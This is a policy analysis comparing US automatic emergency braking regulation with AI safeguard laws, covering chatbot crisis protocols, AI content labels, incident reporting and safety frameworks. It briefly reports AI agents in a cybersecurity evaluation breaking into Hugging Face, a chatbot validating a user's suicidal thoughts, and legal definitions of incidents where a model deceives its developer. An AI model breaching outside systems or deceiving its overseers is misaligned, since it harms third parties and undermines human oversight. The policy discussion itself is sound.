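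Users should also be able to appeal, because a developer can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about. The number of appeals would be as poor a measure of the false-block rate as complaints are of phantom braking, since most people will reword the question or go elsewhere. The share of appeals that succeed wouldn't measure that rate well either, but the successful ones would show which kinds of harmless requests the filter blocks.

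## Setting the deadline, checking compliance and revising the rule

NHTSA began testing AEB for its consumer ratings in 2010. Under the delay it proposed in November 2026, most carmakers would have to meet the federal standard from September 2031, 21 years later. For more than half of that time, the government had not decided to require AEB. Lawmakers who want to require an AI safeguard must answer the same questions about timing, enforcement and revision in far less time.

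### Ratings, a pledge and a law

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which issues federal star ratings, promoted these systems long before any law required them. The agency recommended forward collision warning from model year 2011 and automatic braking from model year 2018. A carmaker that left them out lost only a favourable mark in the ratings.

In March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had each promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds (3,900 kg) fully loaded and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated at the time that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. Consumer groups had already petitioned for a binding rule, and the agency rejected the petition in January 2017.

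The carmakers kept their promise. Stellantis was the last to do so, according to IIHS, by fitting AEB to every heavier pickup and van it built in the year to August 2026. But the pledge required little. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 5 mph in tests at both 12 and 25 mph, so it could still hit the car ahead at 20 mph. It also qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in the 12 mph test, even if it did nothing at 25 mph. Heavier vehicles had no target of their own, so a company that sold few of them could have left AEB out of them and still reached 95% overall.

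*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) traces the present dispute to the infrastructure law of November 2021. In that law, Congress ordered a minimum performance standard for AEB but left the compliance date to the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA. NHTSA published the standard in May 2024 and set the compliance date for September 2029.

### What the rule adds to a feature most cars already have

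Simply putting AEB into the new cars that lack it would bring a small benefit. If AEB prevents 49% of front-to-rear crashes, as PARTS found, and 10% of new cars lack it, as in 2022, adding it to those cars would cut such crashes among new cars by about 9%. If only 5% lack it, as the pledge implies, the reduction would be under 5%.

NHTSA could achieve much more by requiring electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, because only about 70% of vehicles had it while it was part of the ratings programme. IIHS has estimated that it roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash, so fitting it to the other 30% would cut such crashes among new cars by about 23%.

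NHTSA uses the 70% figure to argue that ratings stall before they reach every car, but the history is less clear. About 29% of model year 2006 vehicles had stability control, and carmakers told NHTSA before it adopted a standard in 2007 that they planned to reach 71% by model year 2011. The share was still rising quickly when the government intervened, and nobody knows where it would have stopped. The 70% figure does show that a rule can get a safeguard into the remaining cars sooner than the market would.

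Ratings can also improve quality. In 2024 IIHS replaced its original AEB test with a higher-speed one that adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, and many carmakers improved their systems within a year. IIHS also partly credits its own tests for the spread of pedestrian detection. These improvements are the best argument that FMVSS 127 is unnecessary, since a private body can raise its standard without years of rulemaking.

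The drawback of ratings is that carmakers can ignore them and can lobby against those issued by the government. David Shepardson of Reuters reported in September 2025 that NHTSA had delayed tougher ratings, including its first for pedestrian AEB, from model year 2026 to 2027. A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published some of the test procedures.

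FMVSS 127's main effect is therefore to set a minimum quality for AEB, including for carmakers that do not compete on ratings. This makes the deadline unusually important, because the stricter tests bring benefits only once carmakers can pass them, whereas a requirement to install AEB could have taken effect almost at once.

### How NHTSA arrived at 2029

By law, a US vehicle safety standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the agency issues it. NHTSA may choose another date if it finds good cause and publishes its reasons. The people who commented on the AEB rule wanted very different dates:

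| Source of the date | Years allowed after the final rule |
|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | 1, or 2 for pedestrian tests in the dark |
| IIHS | 1, as a phase-in |
| NHTSA's proposal of 2023 | 3, or 4 for the hardest pedestrian tests in the dark |
| NHTSA's final rule of 2024 | 5 |
| The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi | 7 or more |
| NHTSA's proposal of 2026 | 7 |

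NHTSA gave carmakers five years mainly because they redesign each model every few years, and changing its sensors or wiring between redesigns is expensive. Five years would let most companies build the new system into a planned redesign and work on false activations at the same time. Because some redesigns would come well before the deadline, the agency expected many models to comply early. Small manufacturers got a sixth year because suppliers tend to serve large companies first.

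When NHTSA lengthened the lead time, it also dropped the stages in its proposal and set the same date for every requirement. Bosch had recommended phasing in the speeds, since it considered those up to 60 km/h achievable on the proposed schedule. Volkswagen and Porsche wanted the required share of compliant cars to rise each year, as NHTSA had done for stability control, when 55% of a company's vehicles had to comply in the first year and all of them in the fourth. A single date is simpler to enforce, but it delays requirements that cars can already meet to allow time for those they cannot.

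The European Union dealt with redesign cycles differently. Each requirement applies first to new types of vehicle, and then, two years later, to every new vehicle that anyone registers. A company designing a new model includes AEB from the start and has two more years to update or withdraw its older models. Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport lists the dates, and Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* explains which equipment each stage covers:

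| EU requirement for cars and vans | New types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |

The EU adopted its regulation in November 2019, and the final stage took effect more than six and a half years later, on schedule, on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). That is not much faster than the American timetable, but Europeans got basic AEB in every new car two years before the final stage. The EU also had an easier task, because its track tests stop at 60 km/h and take place in daylight.

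### The lawsuit and the proposal to wait until 2031

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal (2025), and objected mainly to the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h.

Three days later a new administration took office and froze recent regulations. NHTSA postponed its November 2024 clarifying amendments to the rule, but the 2029 deadline stayed in place. In February the government asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The carmakers did not object, and Harris and colleagues report that the court agreed within four days. The case was still on hold when they wrote in April 2026, so no judge had decided whether the standard was practicable.

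On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed new deadlines of September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. It attributes the delay to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. That may not be the whole explanation, because Sidley notes that NHTSA's spring 2025 regulatory agenda already listed a two-year extension, long before the agency published those results.

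Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay". The group points out that most new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to comply. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

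The spread of AEB is weak support for this, since the dispute is about whether AEB can pass the hardest tests. The comparison with driverless cars is stronger support but incomplete, because a robotaxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

NHTSA forecasts that each model year built to the standard would prevent 362 deaths over its lifetime, so a two-year delay could result in up to 724 more deaths. The actual number is probably lower because carmakers will keep improving AEB in the meantime. It would be lower still if NHTSA delayed only the high-speed and low-light tests, which are the ones its evidence concerns, and kept the 2029 deadline for the rest. The proposal also reduces the advantage of any company that invested early and shows the others that they can benefit from waiting.

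NHTSA has asked for data on whether carmakers can meet the standard, on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Because NHTSA decided in 2024 not to require cars to record AEB activations, it will mostly have to rely on the data companies choose to send. Companies that want more time have a strong incentive to submit their worst results. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

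### Checking cars after they go on sale

NHTSA buys and tests a sample of cars, and it has two other sources of information, which cover faults that no standard mentions.

Since the TREAD Act of 2000, which Congress passed after tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed many people, vehicle manufacturers have had to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days. A related series of violations of these rules can bring penalties of up to about $139 million.

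The other source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies must report serious crashes within days. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name, so outsiders can look for patterns too.

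The order does not cover AEB on its own, because AEB neither steers nor controls speed continuously. If AEB brakes for a shadow while no other driver assistance is on, and another car hits the braking car from behind, nobody has to report the crash under the order. NHTSA will learn about such cases mainly from complaints and the manufacturers' regular data.

Crash reports are also hard to compare across companies. In the first data set, published in 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these counts. It did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on, and Tesla could detect crashes remotely while some rivals had to wait for a customer to report them.

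Companies may also omit important facts from their reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. The United States had no standard for how well the robotaxi should drive, but NHTSA could still punish the company for hiding what happened.

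Manufacturers can often fix a software fault in every car remotely, but the fix may not work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them an over-the-air update with stronger checks that drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Updates could also make a safeguard worse. US law forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment they installed to meet a safety standard, even after the sale. AI rules need a similar ban. A company that retrains a misuse filter to reduce false blocks might accidentally make it block fewer dangerous requests, so the regulator should also require companies to repeat the official test after each significant change.

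Recalls work less well for AI when the developer has published its model for anyone to download. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies that people already have. For these models, the regulator has to do nearly all its checking before release.

### How much lead time AI safeguards need

The AI evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks.

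A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If it continued for one more year, models would complete tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Over five years, the lead time NHTSA gave carmakers in 2024, task length would grow about 100,000-fold. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but a regulator that wrote a test for today's models and made it binding in 2031 would know almost nothing about the models it would cover.

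METR's tasks are largely about software, so the trend is of little use for judging some safeguards. A chatbot's crisis protocol addresses much the same problem whether the model can handle one-hour or hundred-hour programming tasks. But a misuse filter has to improve as models do, because a more capable model can give more dangerous help.

Developers also need less time than carmakers do. They do not have to fit a new sensor or wait for a factory to change over, and a filter that runs on the company's servers protects every user as soon as the company switches it on. Car rules have a long lead time, and old vehicles then stay on the road for many years. Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 about two months after launch. Building a new filter and measuring its false blocks on real traffic would take longer than changing an existing one, but three to twelve months looks reasonable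 for a safeguard that several companies already run.

A rule can also tie the duty to an event instead of a date. The EU's approach to new types of car would be easy to adapt to AI, since a regulator could require the safeguard in any model released after the rule takes effect and give older models a few more months. Developers replace their models so often that most users would soon have the safeguard.

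NHTSA misjudged how quickly AEB would improve, and a regulator could make the same mistake when setting a deadline for an AI safeguard, because models can become more capable without becoming easier to control. The regulator should set the first pass mark at a level that some products already reach and set later deadlines for harder requirements. If it has to postpone a harder requirement, the easier ones can still take effect.

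### What makes a pledge worth having

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed with the White House to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-made content. Others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, so the scores measure openness better than behaviour.

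The carmakers' pledge was easier to judge than a promise to "invest in safeguards" because it named a feature, a test, a percentage and a date. NHTSA and IIHS published each company's progress, so anyone could see in 2023 which ones had reached 95%.

A similar AI pledge might commit companies to run a crisis protocol on at least 95% of consumer chatbot conversations by a given month and to publish the results of a shared test. It would probably arrive sooner than a law and would produce evidence for one. Like the AEB pledge, it would be weakened by companies' tendency to choose a test they can pass when they write their own. The government would also have to avoid treating the pledge as a substitute for a rule. NHTSA turned down a binding AEB rule less than a year after the carmakers made their pledge, and the country had no performance standard until Congress ordered one.

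### Reporting AI incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets deadlines by severity. A developer that signs it has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

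The AI incidents that developers must report in California include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They do not include a chatbot mishandling a conversation with a suicidal teenager. A state that requires chatbots to have a crisis protocol would therefore need to separately require companies to report the protocol's failures, or it would learn about them mainly from lawsuits and newspapers.

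The reports would be more useful if they showed how much people use the system. NHTSA could not say how far each company's cars had driven, but a chatbot company knows how many conversations it handled and how often its safeguard acted. A regulator could ask for those totals with each report. The regulator would still miss harm that happens after the conversation ends, unless doctors, families and users can report too.

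Deciding what to publish is harder. California will release only anonymous summaries, which protects users and may encourage companies to be frank, but prevents outsiders from noticing that one product keeps failing in the same way. NHTSA names the company and withholds personal details, which is a better model for most incidents. An exception makes sense where the details would teach people how to defeat a misuse filter.

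Near misses also matter, particularly for rare harms. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. AI developers could similarly report when an attacker gets past a filter without causing harm. Without some protection from penalties, a company that looks hard for its own failures would have more to fear from the regulator than one that does not.

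### California's suit against OpenAI

California is also testing enforcement after harm has occurred. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is less than three weeks old, and its outcome is uncertain.

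A lawsuit has a great advantage over a feature mandate because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the hazard. No legislature, for example, had required a particular barrier between test agents and other companies' computers. A court can also make a company hand over internal documents that a regulator might never see. But a suit usually comes after the damage and takes years, and if it settles, other developers may learn little about what they should have done. NHTSA's power to order a recall falls between a mandate and a lawsuit, because the agency can use it before anyone is hurt.

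Standards and lawsuits also affect each other. A plaintiff who can point to an official test has an easier time showing that a safeguard was inadequate. Companies will argue that passing the test proves they were careful. US vehicle law states that meeting a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges make through their decisions.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit by a driver whose 1987 car had no airbag. The government had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection and phase them in gradually, and the court held, five to four, that a jury could not in effect require airbags sooner. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt because letting carmakers choose the type of belt had not been an important aim of the standard. An AI rule with a long lead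 time should therefore state whether people can still sue a company whose system lacked the safeguard before the deadline.

### Planning the revision

FMVSS 127 sets no date for NHTSA to review it. The agency can amend the rule at any time, but it has to propose the change, take comments and defend the result. So far, most of the pressure to revise has come from the companies that must comply. The EU's vehicle safety regulation requires the European Commission to report on how well the required systems work by July 2027 and every five years after that.

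Five years between reviews is too long for AI. A yearly review is more realistic, and the regulator should base it on new data about false blocks, missed cases and incidents. California's 2026 law requires a state department to consider each year whether the law's definitions of covered models and developers are out of date. But the department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to find time to make them. It would be better to let the regulator update the test on its own authority and leave the choice of hazard and safeguard to the legislature.

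A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. Such a clause would have ended the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars without a special rulemaking. But a good safeguard could also lapse because a legislature is too busy or divided to renew it, and companies that expect a rule to lapse have less reason to invest in meeting it.

A test of a misuse filter may be useless within months, but the duty to stop the model from helping with biological weapons will probably make sense for many years. The official test could therefore expire after 12 months unless the regulator renews or replaces it, while the duty stays in force. If the regulator missed that date, the developer would still have to run the filter and publish the results of its own tests, but it could no longer cite a pass on the expired test as proof that the filter works.

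## Judging the AI laws that already require particular safeguards

Several governments already require particular AI safeguards, but mostly have no official test for them. California and New York require companion chatbots to respond when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts. The European Union and China require developers to mark AI-made content. The US Congress is considering several draft laws.

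The steps so far give six things to check in each law: the evidence behind the safeguard, the test, the limit on false activations, the lead time, the enforcement, and the plan for revising the rule.

### Crisis protocols in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game chatbots that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

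*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), archived by AGORA, forbids operators to let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is not human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

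Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law puts no public agency in charge of enforcing it.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. The penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

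California's wording is stronger in one respect, because it covers what the chatbot produces as well as the referral. In the test described earlier, Grok gave crisis line numbers while validating a user's suicidal thoughts. An operator whose protocol allowed such replies could be breaking the law in California, but in New York it could argue that giving the helpline number was a reasonable effort.

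The two laws also differ on which chatbots they cover. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could claim that exemption, even though people in crisis also confide in these chatbots. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, which makes it harder to avoid. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

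### A count of referrals does not measure detection

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. This is the only regular data on results that either law requires, and it will be hard to interpret. Take two chatbots with a million conversations each, of which 1,000 involve a user at risk:

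| Invented example | At-risk users referred | Other users referred by mistake | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Chatbot A identifies three times as many people in danger and makes a seventh as many mistakes, but both operators would report the same number of referrals. The office could not ask for more detail, such as the number of conversations, because SB 243 limits the report to the referral count and descriptions of the operator's protocols.

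SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". A regulator could develop this clause into a test, but the clause doesn't specify a method or an acceptable error rate. Clinical tools such as the Columbia scale consist of set questions for a patient to answer, so an operator can't simply apply them to a conversation about something else.

### Stricter laws for children

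On 10 September 2026 California adopted a second chatbot law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. From July 2027 it adds many duties for operators that let children use companion chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

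The operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. The lawyers Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. The attorney general's regulations, due by the end of 2026, will set the standard for web browsers.

Some of these duties are easy to test. Anyone with a child's account and a clock can check the two-hour limit. Others depend on judgement. For example, two laboratories could easily disagree about what counts as reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

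Adam's Law comes closer than SB 243 to requiring evidence that safeguards work. Operators must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and an independent auditor must describe the tests each operator ran on its safeguards. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why, which is sensible. But the operator chooses the tests, and the law sets no pass mark. The first audits are due by January 2029, and operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

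Outsiders will learn little from the audits. The attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause. The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website. Legislators removed three provisions from earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) tracks: a requirement that the attorney general publish an annual report on the audits, a general duty not to expose children to unreasonable risk, and punitive damages.

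The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million, far more than the penalties for a year of violations under New York's 2025 law.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California will not require operators to remind children to take a break. When a legislature replaces one safeguard with another, it should end the old duty on the day the new one begins.

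New York also went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bans twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects, so general-purpose chatbots cannot claim the exemption. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies 65 days to comply. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer several ways to check age, including one that does not require government identification, and delete the age data afterwards.

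### Labels in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

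These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this was the only extension to Article 50, although many people saw the Omnibus as a general delay. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, but the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

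The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems much further, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures ready first. The trade publication Net Influencer (2026) attributes it to industry opposition, which was strongest against the postponed rules. Both explanations could be true. The EU kept the deadline for the duties that companies could already meet and postponed the others, whereas NHTSA's 2026 proposal would postpone all of FMVSS 127.

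A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

### Labels in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, requires two kinds of label. A visible or audible label tells people that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata records its origin. If a service lets users download or copy the content, the file must also carry the visible or audible label.

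Unlike the EU, China also places duties on the platforms that distribute content. They must check files for the hidden label and show a notice to viewers. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A service may turn off the visible label for a user who asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

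A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of the labels. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) lists text, superscripts, speech and a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code among the permitted forms. Lettering on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. This is a clear example of a design standard, and an inspector could check the size of the lettering by measuring it.

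The measures set no penalties of their own. Loeb & Loeb explain that internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting authorities handle violations under existing laws. Within days of the start date, Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, notices or detection tools. This reporting does not show that fewer people were deceived.

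### How the laws compare

| Law | Evidence before the mandate | Objective test | Limit on false activations | Lead time | Enforcement | Review of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Of the harm, but little on protocols | Only for the timed reminder | None | 80 days | Private lawsuits | None set |
| New York's 2025 law | Of the harm, but little on protocols | Only for the timed notices | None | 180 days | Attorney general | None set |
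| California's Adam's Law | Of the harm, with mixed field data on age checks | Only for time limits and similar settings | None | Almost ten months for most duties | Prosecutors, injured children and audits | None set |
| EU Article 50 | Small and mixed effects | Partly | Partly | Two years | Large fines | By August 2028, then every four years |
| China's labelling measures | Small and mixed effects | Yes, for the format | Partly | Under six months | Several agencies, under other laws | None set |

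The laws are precise about safeguards a computer can carry out without judgement, such as counting three hours or writing a tag into a file, but vague about safeguards that have to recognise something, such as a person in danger. By contrast, most of the detail in FMVSS 127 concerns whether the car recognises a hazard and responds in time.

The EU's entry under "objective test" was the hardest to decide. Article 50 requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". These words describe a result, so adding a mark isn't enough. A regulator could measure robustness by cropping and compressing 1,000 marked images and counting how many marks a detector still finds. But Article 50 doesn't set a passing score, and the code of practice that fills in some of the detail is voluntary.

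The two years of lead time also helped companies less than it might seem, because the Commission published the code of practice only in June 2026 and adopted its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. China published its technical standard with the measures in March 2025 (Inside Privacy, 2025, a law firm's blog). Chinese companies therefore knew the required format throughout their lead time, although it was much shorter.

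To limit false activations, the EU exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing, so a photographer who brightens a picture does not get an "AI-made" mark on it. China has platforms match the label to the evidence, marking content as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform only detects signs of it. Neither law limits how often a platform or detector may wrongly mark real photographs, which matters because labels also make people doubt true content.

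The chatbot laws don't limit how often a safeguard can be triggered by mistake. An operator can comply by showing a helpline number whenever someone mentions death, and a grieving user or a crime writer would soon learn to ignore it. Under Adam's Law, an adult mistaken for a child could face a two-hour daily limit, and the law sets no maximum error rate for age checks.

The chatbot laws set shorter deadlines than the five years NHTSA gave carmakers, but these are easier to defend than the comparison suggests because several large chatbots already gave out helpline numbers. However, 65 days is too short for New York's second law, which requires age checks as well as changes to how the chatbot behaves.

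### A draft in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

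The comparison above leaves out this draft because it mainly requires an audit of the developer, so there is no particular safeguard to judge. Twice-yearly audits would at least keep up with new models better than the two-year cycle in Adam's Law.

Senate negotiators have considered a bill closer to whole-system approval. A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

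The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is a feature mandate. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. An inspector could time the disclosures, as in New York, but the bill would not require anyone to measure whether they help.

### Laws that let developers write the standard

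Other laws require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires this of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

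Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the Californian law, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* (2026). The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version replaced that prohibition, which depended on judging the whole model, with a duty to publish and follow a plan.

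The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding, and signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets them.

These laws resemble American self-certification, except that carmakers certify that they meet a standard written by NHTSA, while under SB 53 the company writes the standard itself and then declares that it has met it. Penalties for broken promises can therefore discourage companies from making precise ones. A developer that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests risks a penalty if it blocks only 98%, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

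SB 243 resembles SB 53 more than its subject suggests. The state chose the hazard and requires operators to maintain a protocol, publish details of it, and include a referral. It leaves most of the other contents, and the protocol's quality, to the operator. Treating SB 243 as a process requirement on a named subject gives a more accurate idea of what it can achieve than treating it as the AI equivalent of FMVSS 127.

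Publishing a framework makes more sense for hazards that nobody can yet test well. Testers can already simulate a suicidal user, so legislators had less reason to let operators decide how well their crisis protocols should work.

### Why the laws have no pass marks

Legislators have rarely explained directly why they set no numerical test, but the records show some of the pressures they faced. In California, they had evidence of harm before they had a way to measure how well safeguards worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cited incidents in which chatbot users had harmed or killed themselves, along with studies that called for both further research and guardrails.

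A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law unless legislators changed requirements it called overly prescriptive and burdensome, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost to startups. The concern about startups has some merit because a test costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, though the exemption from audits until 2032 partly addresses it.

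Before SB 243 passed, legislators replaced its independent audits with self-reporting, and some supporters then withdrew, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Eleven months later, Adam's Law brought audits back for children's chatbots, which suggests that those supporters' concern had merit.

California also came close to adopting a standard that was too strict. A 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other listed behaviour, as the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) summarises it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using such products. His concern was reasonable, because almost any model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries often enough, and a "foreseeably capable" standard would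 not allow even a low error rate.

The state considered a standard that perhaps no chatbot could meet, then adopted laws with no standard. A middle option would be to set maximum rates of missed cases and false alarms. A regulator could update these limits, which addresses the usual objection that a number would soon be out of date. The EU did something similar when it put the duty in the AI Act and left the technical detail to guidelines and a code.

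### The free-speech objection

American companies can challenge some of these safeguards as compelled speech, arguing that the government is forcing them to deliver a message. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that will make websites display warnings written by the state. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to stop the state from using the websites as its mouthpieces. NetChoice has made the same argument in California against mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

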